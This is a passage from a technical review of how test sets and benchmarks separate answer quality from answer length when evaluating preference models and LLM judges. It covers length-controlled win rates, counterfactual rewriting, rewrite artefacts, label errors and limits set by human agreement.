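The $\theta$ terms are the general strength of the two models. In the middle term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly the length difference sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 2,000 words counts for little more than an extra 1,000. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero and averages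 the probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose an assistant is weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$ and $\phi_{m,b}=1.2$, and we ignore the last term. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $1.2\times\tanh(1)$, or 0.91, and the judge picks the assistant with a probability of 63%. Without the length term, the probability is 40%.

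To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, the team asked the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks assistants by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Across the 38 models compared, that difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance ($p=0.07$).

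The regression can separate strength from length only if an assistant's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, and an assistant's answers are always 300 words longer than the baseline's, the assistant wins every time, and the data fit a strong assistant and a biased judge equally well. Dubois and colleagues also added a small penalty that keeps $\phi$ close to zero, to stop developers from cutting off bad answers so that their losses are attributed to length. In this example, the penalty makes the regression lean towards attributing the wins to the assistant's strength.

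Hu and colleagues object that the adjusted figures don't match human judgements. They had people compare three kinds of GPT-4 answer with the baseline: concise ones, detailed ones, and ones prompted for detail, relevance and logic.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, relevant and logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary AlpacaEval pairs | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Judge, ordinary AlpacaEval pairs | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
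| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, AdapAlpaca pairs | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Judge, AdapAlpaca pairs | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled figures differ from people's choices on the ordinary pairs by 24, 7 and 17 points. However, the responses in those pairs differ in length, which also influences people's choices, while the adjustment estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. People's choices on the matched pairs are a fairer standard, and the length-controlled figures differ from those by 6, 2 and 10 points. The judge's win rates on AdapAlpaca are still clearly closer, within about a point of people's.

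In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) use a looser form of matching for EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handmade test cases covering six kinds of bias, including length. To keep length from interfering in the cases for the other five, such as a weakness for impressive-looking details, they edited the answers until neither was more than twice as long as the other. They chose that limit because one of their judge models became noticeably less accurate once the bad answer was over twice as long as the good one.

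Limiting the length ratio between two answers doesn't control which one is longer. A scorer that always picks the longer answer would get 0% if the bad answer were 1.8 times as long in every case, and 100% if the good answer were. The limit is also based on a single judge, and another might react to smaller differences.

Some benchmarks don't try to balance length. In *Long-form RewardBench*, a set for answers of hundreds or thousands of words, the chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) defend this by arguing that a longer answer to such a prompt often contains more useful information. In the four parts of the set where language models judged which answer was better, the chosen answers are between 33% and 55% longer than the rejected ones. In the mathematics part, where the label depends on whether the solution is correct, they are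 5% longer. The judges' preference for longer answers may explain some of the difference, though the stronger models that supplied many of the chosen answers may also write more.

The same paper has a second test that handles length better. The team planted one error at different points in answers of different lengths and checked whether models detected it. One error hardly changes an answer's length, so length doesn't reveal whether an answer contains one. Ordinary preference models performed about equally well on short and long answers, while language models that write out a verdict became less reliable as length changed. The position of the error affected both kinds of model.

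### Pairs in which length points the wrong way

Another design keeps only the equivalent of RM-Bench's hard comparisons. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents *JudgeBiasBench*, which covers 12 kinds of bias, including length. For each kind, the team drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and rewrote answers to add the misleading feature. A strong language model then checked the results, and the team dropped any pair in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. In their example of length bias, the correct answer is just "0.9 > 0.11", while the wrong one is a longer sentence that mentions a detailed examination of the decimals and then gets the comparison wrong.

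Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from error. A judge that gives the square root of 36 as 7 has made an error, and changing the style of the answers won't fix it. They therefore measure bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the rewriting. Suppose a judge ranks 400 of 500 original pairs correctly, then gets 100 of those 400 wrong once the worse answer is made longer. The bias affects 25% of the 400 pairs, and the 100 original errors are excluded. One of the six bias types in EvalBiasBench is a preference for the familiar meaning of an idiom even when the sentence means something else. Zhou and colleagues argue that, by their standard, this is a lack of knowledge.

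*BiasReducer* introduced *Arena-StyleConflict*, a test set of 1,000 pairs of unrewritten answers drawn from 140,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena. The pairs come from single-turn English conversations without code and with a clear winner. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown, but the visitor voted for the shorter one.

The answers in a conflict set are real, so they contain no artefacts of rewriting. A scorer that always picks the longer answer gets 0%, but one that always picks the shorter answer gets 100%. A high score may therefore mean that a model has replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones. RM-Bench would reveal this through low accuracy on its easy pairs, but a conflict set has no easy pairs.

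Selecting pairs by their votes also selects some pairs where the vote was wrong. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 65% of the pairs that meet the length condition, and that visitors spot the better answer 80% of the time. They would correctly vote for the shorter answer in 28% of these pairs (0.35 × 0.8) and mistakenly in 13% (0.65 × 0.2). The conflict set keeps both groups, so the shorter answer is better in only 28 of every 41 pairs, and a perfect judge of quality would score about 68%.

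### One answer at several lengths

The simplest test compares a model's scores for the same answer at three lengths, so it needs no wrong answer. Cai and colleagues ran it on their baseline models. Hu and colleagues ran a rougher version on ten widely used preference models, using concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. Scores were highest for the detailed answers and lowest for the concise ones. However, they didn't hold the meaning constant, and a detailed answer tells the reader more, so some of the difference in scores may be deserved.

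The slope of the scores is hard to interpret on its own, since doubling every score doubles the slope. Comparing it with how much the same model raises the score for correctness helps. Suppose a model scores 50-, 100- and 200-word versions of an answer at 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2, a rise of 0.8 per 100 words, and scores a correct answer 0.5 above an incorrect one of the same length. An incorrect answer then needs about 63 extra words to score as high as the correct one.

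Fein and colleagues measured something similar without rewriting answers. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and correlated score with length separately for each prompt. The correlations were weak, averaging 0.10 in absolute value across their five models. On RewardBench 2, with the answers to all prompts pooled, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B was 0.27, although the same model penalised padding in the mathematics experiment. A pooled correlation reflects differences between prompts as well as any effect of length on a model's scores. If some prompts attract answers that are both long and good, scores will rise with length even when length itself has no effect on them.

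### When the designs disagree

The table compares the designs by what they control. The entries for a length-only scorer assume that the rewriting worked as intended.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Length-only scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | The correct and the incorrect content | Style of both answers | About 100% easy, 50% normal, 0% hard |
| School mathematics | The incorrect answer | Length of the correct answer | Just under 50% short, nearly 100% padded |
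| AdapAlpaca | Length, to within 200 words | Which model wrote the answer | About 50% |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Length, by calculation | Which model wrote the answer | About 50% if lengths vary enough |
| EvalBiasBench, types other than length | Length ratio, at most two | Another misleading feature | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| JudgeBiasBench, length | Which answer is better | Length of the worse answer | Near 0% |
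| Arena-StyleConflict | Nothing; selection only | Nothing | 0% |
| One answer at several lengths | Meaning | Length | A steep rise in score |

*BiasReducer* reports the accuracy of its five models, before any correction, on three of these sets. The JudgeBiasBench column covers seven kinds of bias, including length. Its figures are plain accuracy, so they reflect other errors as well as bias.

| Preference model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
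|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The Skywork model is first on two sets and second to last on the third. InternLM2 is last on JudgeBiasBench and first on Arena-StyleConflict. The rankings must differ partly because the sets use different criteria to label the better answer. On RM-Bench the better answer is the correct one, while on Arena-StyleConflict it is the one a visitor preferred, perhaps for its tone or because it was quicker to read.

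The mathematics experiment included two other models trained with the same procedure as the Skywork model, but from different sizes of Qwen3. Both gave correct solutions lower scores for being long. On Arena-StyleConflict, the Skywork model scored the longer answer higher in 77% of the pairs. A single figure for "length bias" would average a penalty in one kind of task with an apparent preference in another.

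## Can a test set isolate quality from length at all?

Most tests that rewrite answers need two versions that differ in length but are equally good. These are hard to write because extra words usually either add information, which improves the answer, or repeat what is already there, which makes it more tedious. The table shows the shortest correct answer to the bread question and two invented expansions.

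| Version | Words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | No. Cold hardens the starch, so bread goes stale faster. Use a bread bin or freezer. |
| Padded | 44 | No, the fridge is not a good place to keep your bread. When you keep bread in the cold, the cold hardens the starch in it, and so it goes stale faster. A bread bin or a freezer is what you should use instead. |
| Informative | 44 | No. Cold hardens the starch, so bread goes stale faster. Use a bread bin for up to three days. To keep it longer, slice and freeze it, then toast the slices from frozen. In hot, humid weather the fridge does at least slow mould. |

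Suppose a preference model scores the short, padded and informative versions 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9. A tester who had only the short and informative versions might attribute the whole 0.9 difference to length, although the padded version is as long as the informative one and scores only 0.3 more than the short one. That 0.3 doesn't measure the effect of length alone either, because the padded version is also more formal and takes nearly three times as long to read. A reader who values brevity would want the padded version to score below the short one.

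To lengthen rejected answers in their quality set, Cai and colleagues told GPT-4o to "add relevant details or elaborations while maintaining the original meaning", which can also improve the answers. Added details won't fix wrong advice, but the rejected answer in this data is the one people ranked second, and it may be only a little less detailed than the winner. Adding details could close that gap, while compressing the answer widens it. A model that gives fair credit for detail would then make more mistakes when the rejected answer is longer, and would look length-biased.

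The team also used two definitions of quality. The prompt for checking rewritten test answers doesn't mention brevity, but the prompt GPT-4o later used to compare trained policies' answers lists conciseness as a criterion. By the later standard, the padded bread answer is worse than the short one, so the two can't serve as a pair of equal quality.

### Desirability and information mass

In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), the first version of their paper on AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues split the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability is how trustworthy the answer is, regardless of length, and covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is how much the answer tells the reader. They represent it by conditional entropy, which measures how much information the text contains beyond what the prompt already gives. For an answer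 $z$ to an instruction $x$, an evaluator $e$ perceives a quality of

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)\times H_e(z\mid x)$$

where $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. Because the two multiply, extra information helps little if the answer is untrustworthy. With invented numbers, the short bread answer might have a desirability of 0.9 and an information mass of 2, for a quality of 1.8. The informative version, with 0.9 and 4, would reach 3.6, and the padded one, with 0.8 and 2, would drop to 1.6. A wrong answer with just as much detail as the informative one but a desirability of 0.2 would get 0.8.

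To test the idea, the team had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under various system prompts. GPT-4 also judged these answers against its own ordinary ones, so a 50% win rate means that a prompt made no difference. To vary desirability, the team kept the answers close to their ordinary length and used five prompts that told the model to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, or to fill its answers with off-topic trivia. All five pushed the win rate well below 50%, while prompts that asked for better answers raised it above 50%.

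Another condition repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. GPT-4 preferred the single copy. When the team used the small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) as the judge, the repeated answers had a much higher win rate. Since the extra text added no information, the small model seems to reward length itself. GPT-4's result is harder to interpret, because a judge could dislike such obvious repetition and still favour long answers that look natural.

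For information mass, the team relied partly on the concise answers, which had a win rate of 16%, and the detailed answers, which had a win rate of 66%. They also compared AdapAlpaca's five sets of baseline answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
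| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The longest answers have six times as many words as the shortest but only 26% more entropy, and over half of the entropy increase comes in the first step up in length. Since word count and entropy rise together, these results can't show which of them the judge responded to.

In the last row, entropy rises but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but this kind of explanation can make the formula fit any result, because a longer answer's win can be attributed to more information and its loss to lower desirability. Testing the formula would require a measure of desirability that doesn't come from the win rate.

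The decomposition also doesn't fit well with AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that the team built on it. The formula makes information a part of quality, but AdapAlpaca matches answers by length so that a model can't gain by supplying more of it. The benchmark therefore measures desirability plus how much information a model can fit into a given number of words.

### What counterfactual pairs can identify

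*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes content and length as two causes of an answer's text, which in turn determines its score. In ordinary data the two causes are correlated, because someone with more to say usually writes more. Comparing naturally occurring answers therefore can't separate their effects. A tester needs a counterfactual, which is the answer as it would have been if only one cause had been different.

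The team produces two types of counterfactual. Content-fixed rewriting changes the length by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences. Length-fixed rewriting removes details, substitutes information or turns figurative expressions into literal ones. The team sorts answers into five length bins, from "very short" to "very long", and counts length as fixed if both answers fall in the same bin. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

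| Pair | Bread example | What a difference in score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different length | Short and padded | Adding words changes the score | Whether the model recognises better content |
| Different content, same length | Padded and informative | The model responds to content when length gives no help | Whether a difference in length would override content |

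A tester has to assume that the effects of content and length are additive to predict the score difference when both vary. Suppose padding raises a score by 0.3 points, and a correct answer leads a wrong one by 0.5 when their lengths match. A short correct answer should then lead a padded wrong one by 0.2. But if the model has more trouble detecting errors in long text, the 0.5 lead might shrink to 0.1, and the 0.3 from padding would put the wrong answer ahead. The tester can find out only by using pairs that differ in both content and length, as in Cai and colleagues' quality set.

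The causal reading also rests on assumptions, including that any preference between two answers of about equal length reflects the quality of their content. But tone, layout and apparent confidence can differ between such answers too, so in practice "content" covers everything except length. The bins are also coarse, so two answers in the "very long" bin could differ by hundreds of words.

To find biased pairs in bulk, Kim and colleagues count preference flips. If a model prefers answer A to answer B, they make several content-fixed versions of each at other lengths, repeat the comparison with each version and calculate

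$$F(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of flipped preferences}}{\text{number of counterfactual comparisons}}$$

A pair counts as length-biased if $F$, the fraction of comparisons that flip, is above 0.5. With three versions of each answer, there are six comparisons, so four flips would give an $F$ of 0.67.

The share of pairs whose ranking flips when answers are rewritten to a different length depends on both the length bias and the original gap in score. Any rewording could flip a pair with a gap of 0.05, while even a strong length bias might not flip one with a gap of 3. Rewording the same answers without changing their length, and counting those flips too, would show how many come from rewording alone.

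### Artefacts of rewriting

A language model asked to change one thing about a text usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text and found that it nearly always corrected typos too. They also rewrote conversations from Anthropic's data twice, first reversing the sentiment and then restoring it. If only sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they didn't.

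Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and leave the original out. To measure the effect of length on the score of a short answer $y$, one would calculate

$$\delta = r\big(x,\text{long}(y)\big)-r\big(x,\text{short}(\text{long}(y))\big)$$

where "long" and "short" are the rewriting steps. Suppose a preference model ignores length but adds 0.3 points for text without typos. A short answer with typos scores 1.0, and its long, corrected rewrite scores 1.3, so a single rewrite suggests a length effect of 0.3. Shortening the rewrite again gives a short answer without typos, which also scores 1.3. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct.

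Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. In their experiments, the double rewrite recovered the true effect, while methods that used one rewrite or none picked up spurious associations.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), a paper on explaining preference models through edited answers, gives a reason to doubt the assumption that rewriting works equally well in both directions. Two language models rated rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38 and 9.44 with the two judges, while those that removed one averaged 7.97 and 8.43. The paper's evidence-guided rewriting method narrowed the difference to about 0.3 points with both judges. The ratings cover attributes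 in general, and they don't show how the poorer rewrites would affect a preference model's scores.

With length, the assumption is bound to fail in one respect, because shortening an answer to a third of its length usually removes content and lengthening it adds content. If GPT-4o shortened the informative bread answer to 16 words, the advice on toasting and the remark about mould would probably disappear. Expanding it again would add different details or padding. The typo corrections would cancel, but the added details would not, because they appear only in the long version. Rewriting twice can therefore remove much of the rewriter's style, but not the differences in information that result from changing the length.

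Cai and colleagues rewrote both answers in every pair, so no original text is compared with rewritten text. This only partly protects against effects of the rewriting itself, because GPT-4o was given different prompts for the chosen and rejected answers. The school mathematics experiment of Fein and colleagues has less protection, since the padded correct answer is a rewrite and the incorrect one is not. Shortening the padded answer again and repeating the test would help show whether the newer models' drop in accuracy came from length or from the rewriting.

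### Checking the rewrites

If the model that checks the rewrites favours long answers, as GPT-4o does in Cai and colleagues' procedure, it can hide the same bias in a preference model. Suppose the checker adds 0.1 points for every ten extra words. A rewrite with 40 extra words would then pass as "equal" only if its content was about 0.4 points worse. A preference model with the same bias would score both versions equally and appear neutral about length, while an unbiased model would score the shorter version higher and appear to favour brevity. In practice the effect would be less exact, because the checker can only answer "better", "worse" or "equal", and small differences in either direction may pass as "equal".

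Fixed rules avoid a shared bias because they don't favour long answers, but they check much less. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing shortcuts in preference models, shortens a chosen answer only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one. It then discards the shortened answer if too few words overlap with the original or, in some domains, if the numbers have changed. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing the overlap, and a good paraphrase may share too few words to pass.

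People can do better, at least where the content is tightly defined. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested programs that score translations without a reference translation. They had a language model rephrase each translation five times, and used a separate scoring program to find pairs that were close in quality but not near-duplicates. Two bilingual annotators then judged each of the 1,851 pairs without being told which version was meant to be shorter. Both annotators rated the two versions equal in quality in all but 92 pairs (5%).

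In a second experiment, the same team made texts longer by adding content. They started with one segment of a document and its professional translation, then added the next segments until there were five. They treated the translations as error-free, so the score should have stayed the same.

| Scoring program | Fall in score from one segment to five (out of 100) | Preference for the shorter of two equal translations, from English | The same, into English |
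|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 2.5 to 9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 5.4 to 13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |

The ranges in the second column cover ten languages. Qwen3-8B's scores fell the most as correct content accumulated, but it showed almost no preference between a wordy and a compact translation of the same text. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the wordier translation in nearly 60% of pairs. A test of "length bias" could therefore show a penalty for length, a preference for it, or neither, depending on whether the extra words add content.

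Quality is easier to separate from length in translation than in most tasks, because the source text determines what a good answer should contain. Adding a fact that isn't in the source is an error, however useful the fact may be. Most questions to an assistant don't set such a clear limit, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether advice on toasting frozen bread improves the answer or strays from the question.

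### Is length part of quality?

ODIN treats length as a nuisance and discards its length output before policy training. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that people rightly want different lengths for different prompts, such as a long answer to an open request like "Explain to me like I'm five" and a direct one to a question about what gives garlic its spice. They argue that suppressing length for both kinds of prompt makes a preference model less accurate.

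Zhao and colleagues also doubt that preference can be treated as independent of length. In summarisation and open-ended question answering, they note, people typically rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one. FiMi-RM nevertheless applies its penalty whatever the prompt.

Bu and colleagues' method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both of ODIN's outputs and adds a third component that reads only the prompt. The final score is

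$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $w$ is the weight that the prompt gives to length. Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.6 and a length score of 0.2, and a long one has 1.4 and 1.0. With a weight of 0.1, the short answer wins by 1.62 to 1.50. With a weight of 0.5, the long one wins by 1.90 to 1.70.

The team trained preference models on WebGPT's comparisons and split the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups. In the table, "balanced" means training data in which length doesn't predict the label.

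| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of score and length | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

If length is a nuisance, the balanced model and ODIN are best, because their error rates differ by only 6 or 7 points between the groups. ALBM's 16-point difference is then a remaining bias, though much smaller than the ordinary model's 45-point difference. But if people had good reasons to want the longer answers, ALBM is the better compromise, because ODIN and the balanced model get 45% of the length-sensitive pairs wrong.

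The data can't distinguish between these readings, because the team sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers rather than by what the prompts asked for. "Length-sensitive" therefore seems to mean only that people chose the longer answer. A pair would go in that group whether the person needed the detail or picked the longer answer out of habit, without reading it closely. Labelling the prompts before anyone saw the answers would avoid this.

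A second experiment comes closer to that. Bu and colleagues took questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and lengthened one answer in each pair while shortening the other. They then measured how much a model's accuracy depended on which answer was longer. ALBM depended more on length in forums where people's ratings correlated more strongly with length, while ODIN's dependence was low. This shows that ALBM adapts to people's habits in each forum, but those habits may not be reasonable, since raters can overvalue length more on one forum than on another.

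The team also trained a policy with each model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the ordinary model's policy. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. ALBM's answers were longer on average than ODIN's (228 against 206), which may have helped with a judge biased toward length. But the ordinary model's policy wrote the longest answers, averaging 261, and still lost to ALBM's more often than it won.

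For a tester, the choice between the two positions changes what counts as a failure.

| Test result | If length is a nuisance | If some prompts call for length |
|---|---|---|
| The padded bread answer outscores the short one | Failure | Failure |
| The informative answer outscores the short one | Failure if the test set treats them as equally good | Success if the user would want the details |
| Longer and shorter versions score the same on every prompt | Success | Failure on prompts that call for depth, if the longer version adds some |
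| More errors when people chose the shorter answer | Sign of length bias | Failure only if the difference is larger than the prompts justify |

Cai and colleagues count length as part of the task when the prompt states a word limit, and otherwise try to keep it from affecting the score. This leaves out requests such as "Explain in detail why bread goes stale", which call for a long answer without giving a number. For such a request, the quality set would still label a compressed version of a good explanation "chosen" over a longer, weaker one, unless GPT-4o's check had flagged that the compressed version no longer did what the user asked.

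## How closely do the test labels match human judgement?

GPT-4o never directly compared the rewritten right and wrong answers in the quality set, so Cai and colleagues had people check the finished labels. Each of 20 volunteers judged 10 randomly drawn pairs. Their preferences matched the labels in 181 of 200 judgements (90.5%).

If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 95%. It is wider if some volunteers match the labels more often than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between two judgements by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval becomes 85% to 96%. The sample may also contain fewer than 200 different pairs. If the team drew each volunteer's 10 pairs separately from a set of 376, it would contain about 157 on average.

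The team told the volunteers to judge only the meaning of the answers and to disregard length and format. This is the right instruction for a test set meant to keep length out of the comparison. But it means the 90.5% reflects how people judge content when asked to, and the same volunteers might choose differently as ordinary users comparing a 50-word answer with a 16-word one.

Guidance of this kind seems to affect what people attend to, or at least what they write down. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a data set from Nvidia, guided annotators towards substance and had them explain each choice. A language model classified the explanations and found stylistic factors, such as politeness, in only 5.9% of them. That figure excludes verbosity, which was one of the data set's own criteria. People also may not notice or mention that length swayed them.

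When a volunteer disagrees with a label, the volunteer may be the one who is wrong. Suppose 95% of the labels are right, and volunteers also judge correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. They would then match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, which is the observed figure. But the match rate would overstate how many labels are right if fluent wrong answers fooled both the volunteers and the people who ranked the original answers.

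### What wrong labels do to a score

Let $q$ be the share of labels that are right, and let $a$ be the share of pairs in which a model picks the answer that is really better. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed accuracy is

$$A_{\text{obs}} = aq + (1-a)(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{A_{\text{obs}}-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

Rc-RM on the instruction-tuned Llama scored 72.44%. With $q=0.905$, its true accuracy is (0.7244 − 0.095)/0.81, or about 78%. A perfect model would score 90.5%, and random guessing would still score 50%. Label errors also shrink the difference between two models' scores, here to 0.81 of its true size, so Rc-RM's observed lead of 16.9 points over the baseline corresponds to a true lead of 20.8 points. Across the volunteer check's interval for $q$, Rc-RM's true accuracy ranges from 75% to 81%.

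The independence assumption is doubtful, because the pairs that people mislabel are probably also hard for the model. If the wrong labels all fall on near-ties where Rc-RM does no better than chance, it matches half of those labels and is 75% accurate on the remaining pairs.

Label errors that favour longer answers do more harm, because they reward the bias the test is meant to detect. If a test has 1,000 pairs, half with a longer chosen answer, and all 95 wrong labels are on pairs where the shorter answer is really better, then the longer answer is better in 405 pairs and the shorter one in 595. The two models in the table are invented and equally good.

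| | Neutral model | Model that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the longer answer is really better | 70% | 92% |
| Right when the shorter answer is really better | 70% | 55% |
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy against the labels | 66.2% | 69.0% |

The model that favours length appears almost 3 points better. Correcting both scores with the formula would make things worse, because it would restore the neutral model's score to 70% but raise the other's to 73%. A length-only scorer would still get its usual 50%, although its true accuracy is 40.5%.

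The design of the quality set gives some protection against errors in the human rankings. If the people who ranked the original bread answers were wrong about which was better, both test pairs made from that prompt would inherit the error. But the chosen answer is longer in one pair and shorter in the other, so such errors don't favour either length.

Errors introduced by the rewriting can bias the labels towards longer or shorter answers. The labels would favour longer answers if GPT-4o's check passed long rewrites that had become worse, and shorter ones if added details made rejected answers better than the answers they were paired with. Reporting the volunteers' agreement separately for pairs labelled in favour of the longer answer and pairs labelled in favour of the shorter one would help to show which problem is more common. With about 100 judgements of each kind, though, only a difference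 of 8 points or more would be detectable.

### How often people agree with one another

Everyday preferences are much less consistent than the volunteers' 90.5% might suggest. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs of answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

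Such figures limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose a share $u$ of people would pick the more popular answer in a pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability $u^2+(1-u)^2$. A model does best by always picking the more popular answer, which matches a single person's vote with probability $u$.

If $u$ is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of $R$ gives a maximum accuracy of

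$$u=\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

At the other extreme, people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The model's maximum accuracy is then $R$, because it gets every unanimous pair right and half of the others. Any other mixture gives a maximum between these two. The maximum is therefore between 80% and 89% for an agreement rate of 80%, and between 56% and 67% for a rate of 56%.

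These limits help interpret results like those in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a website where researchers compare long answers about the scientific literature. The best automatic judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the researchers' votes. If researchers agreed with one another 80% of the time, the judge could still improve by at least 14.9 percentage points. If they agreed 60% of the time, the highest match rate any judge could reach would be between 60% and 72%, and o3 might already be close to it.

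The limits apply when the label is one person's vote. A majority vote is more predictable because individual quirks partly cancel out. This is how the language model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* could match the human majority in 72.0% of cases even though two people agreed in only 56.0%. This doesn't show that the model judges persuasiveness better than people do, since a second panel's majority vote would also be more predictable than a single person's vote.

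*TASTE* (2026), a data set of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, calculates its accuracy ceiling from the votes of five-person panels. For each pair, it divides the larger number of votes by five, so a 4–1 split gives 80%. The average over all pairs is 74.1%. *TASTE* presents this as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but the formula overstates that accuracy for 3–2 splits. In a 3–2 split, each rater on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and each rater on the losing side disagrees with the majority of the others. If ties count as half, the accuracy is 30%, but the formula gives 60%. A model can also legitimately exceed 74.1% if it agrees with the majority more often than a single designer does. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for each kind of split, which avoids relying on a single ceiling.

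People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal memories and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
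|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have switched to "about the same" instead of the other answer, so outright reversals could be less common than the table suggests. Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their preference model only on pairs where the participant had found one answer much better. The model was 72.8% accurate, close to the 73.9% of such choices that people repeated. But a model that knew each person's settled preference could exceed that repeat rate. By the formula above, the maximum accuracy could be as high as 85%.

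Removing unclear cases can make people look much more consistent than they are. Researchers often report agreement as weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. They had three to five people rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart.

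If five people give ratings of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, two prefer the first answer and three prefer the second. The procedure keeps only 1, 2 and 2, so the pair looks unanimous. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated answers one at a time, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a similar selection and other quality controls. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which studied disagreement and kept it in the data, found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's individual ratings and 0.268 for another collection with four annotators per pair.

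Leaving evenly split pairs out of a test set is reasonable, because their labels carry almost no information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of the same answers to open-ended questions and found pairs where support was spread almost evenly over all the options. But a model's accuracy on the remaining pairs will overstate how often it predicts what an ordinary user wants.

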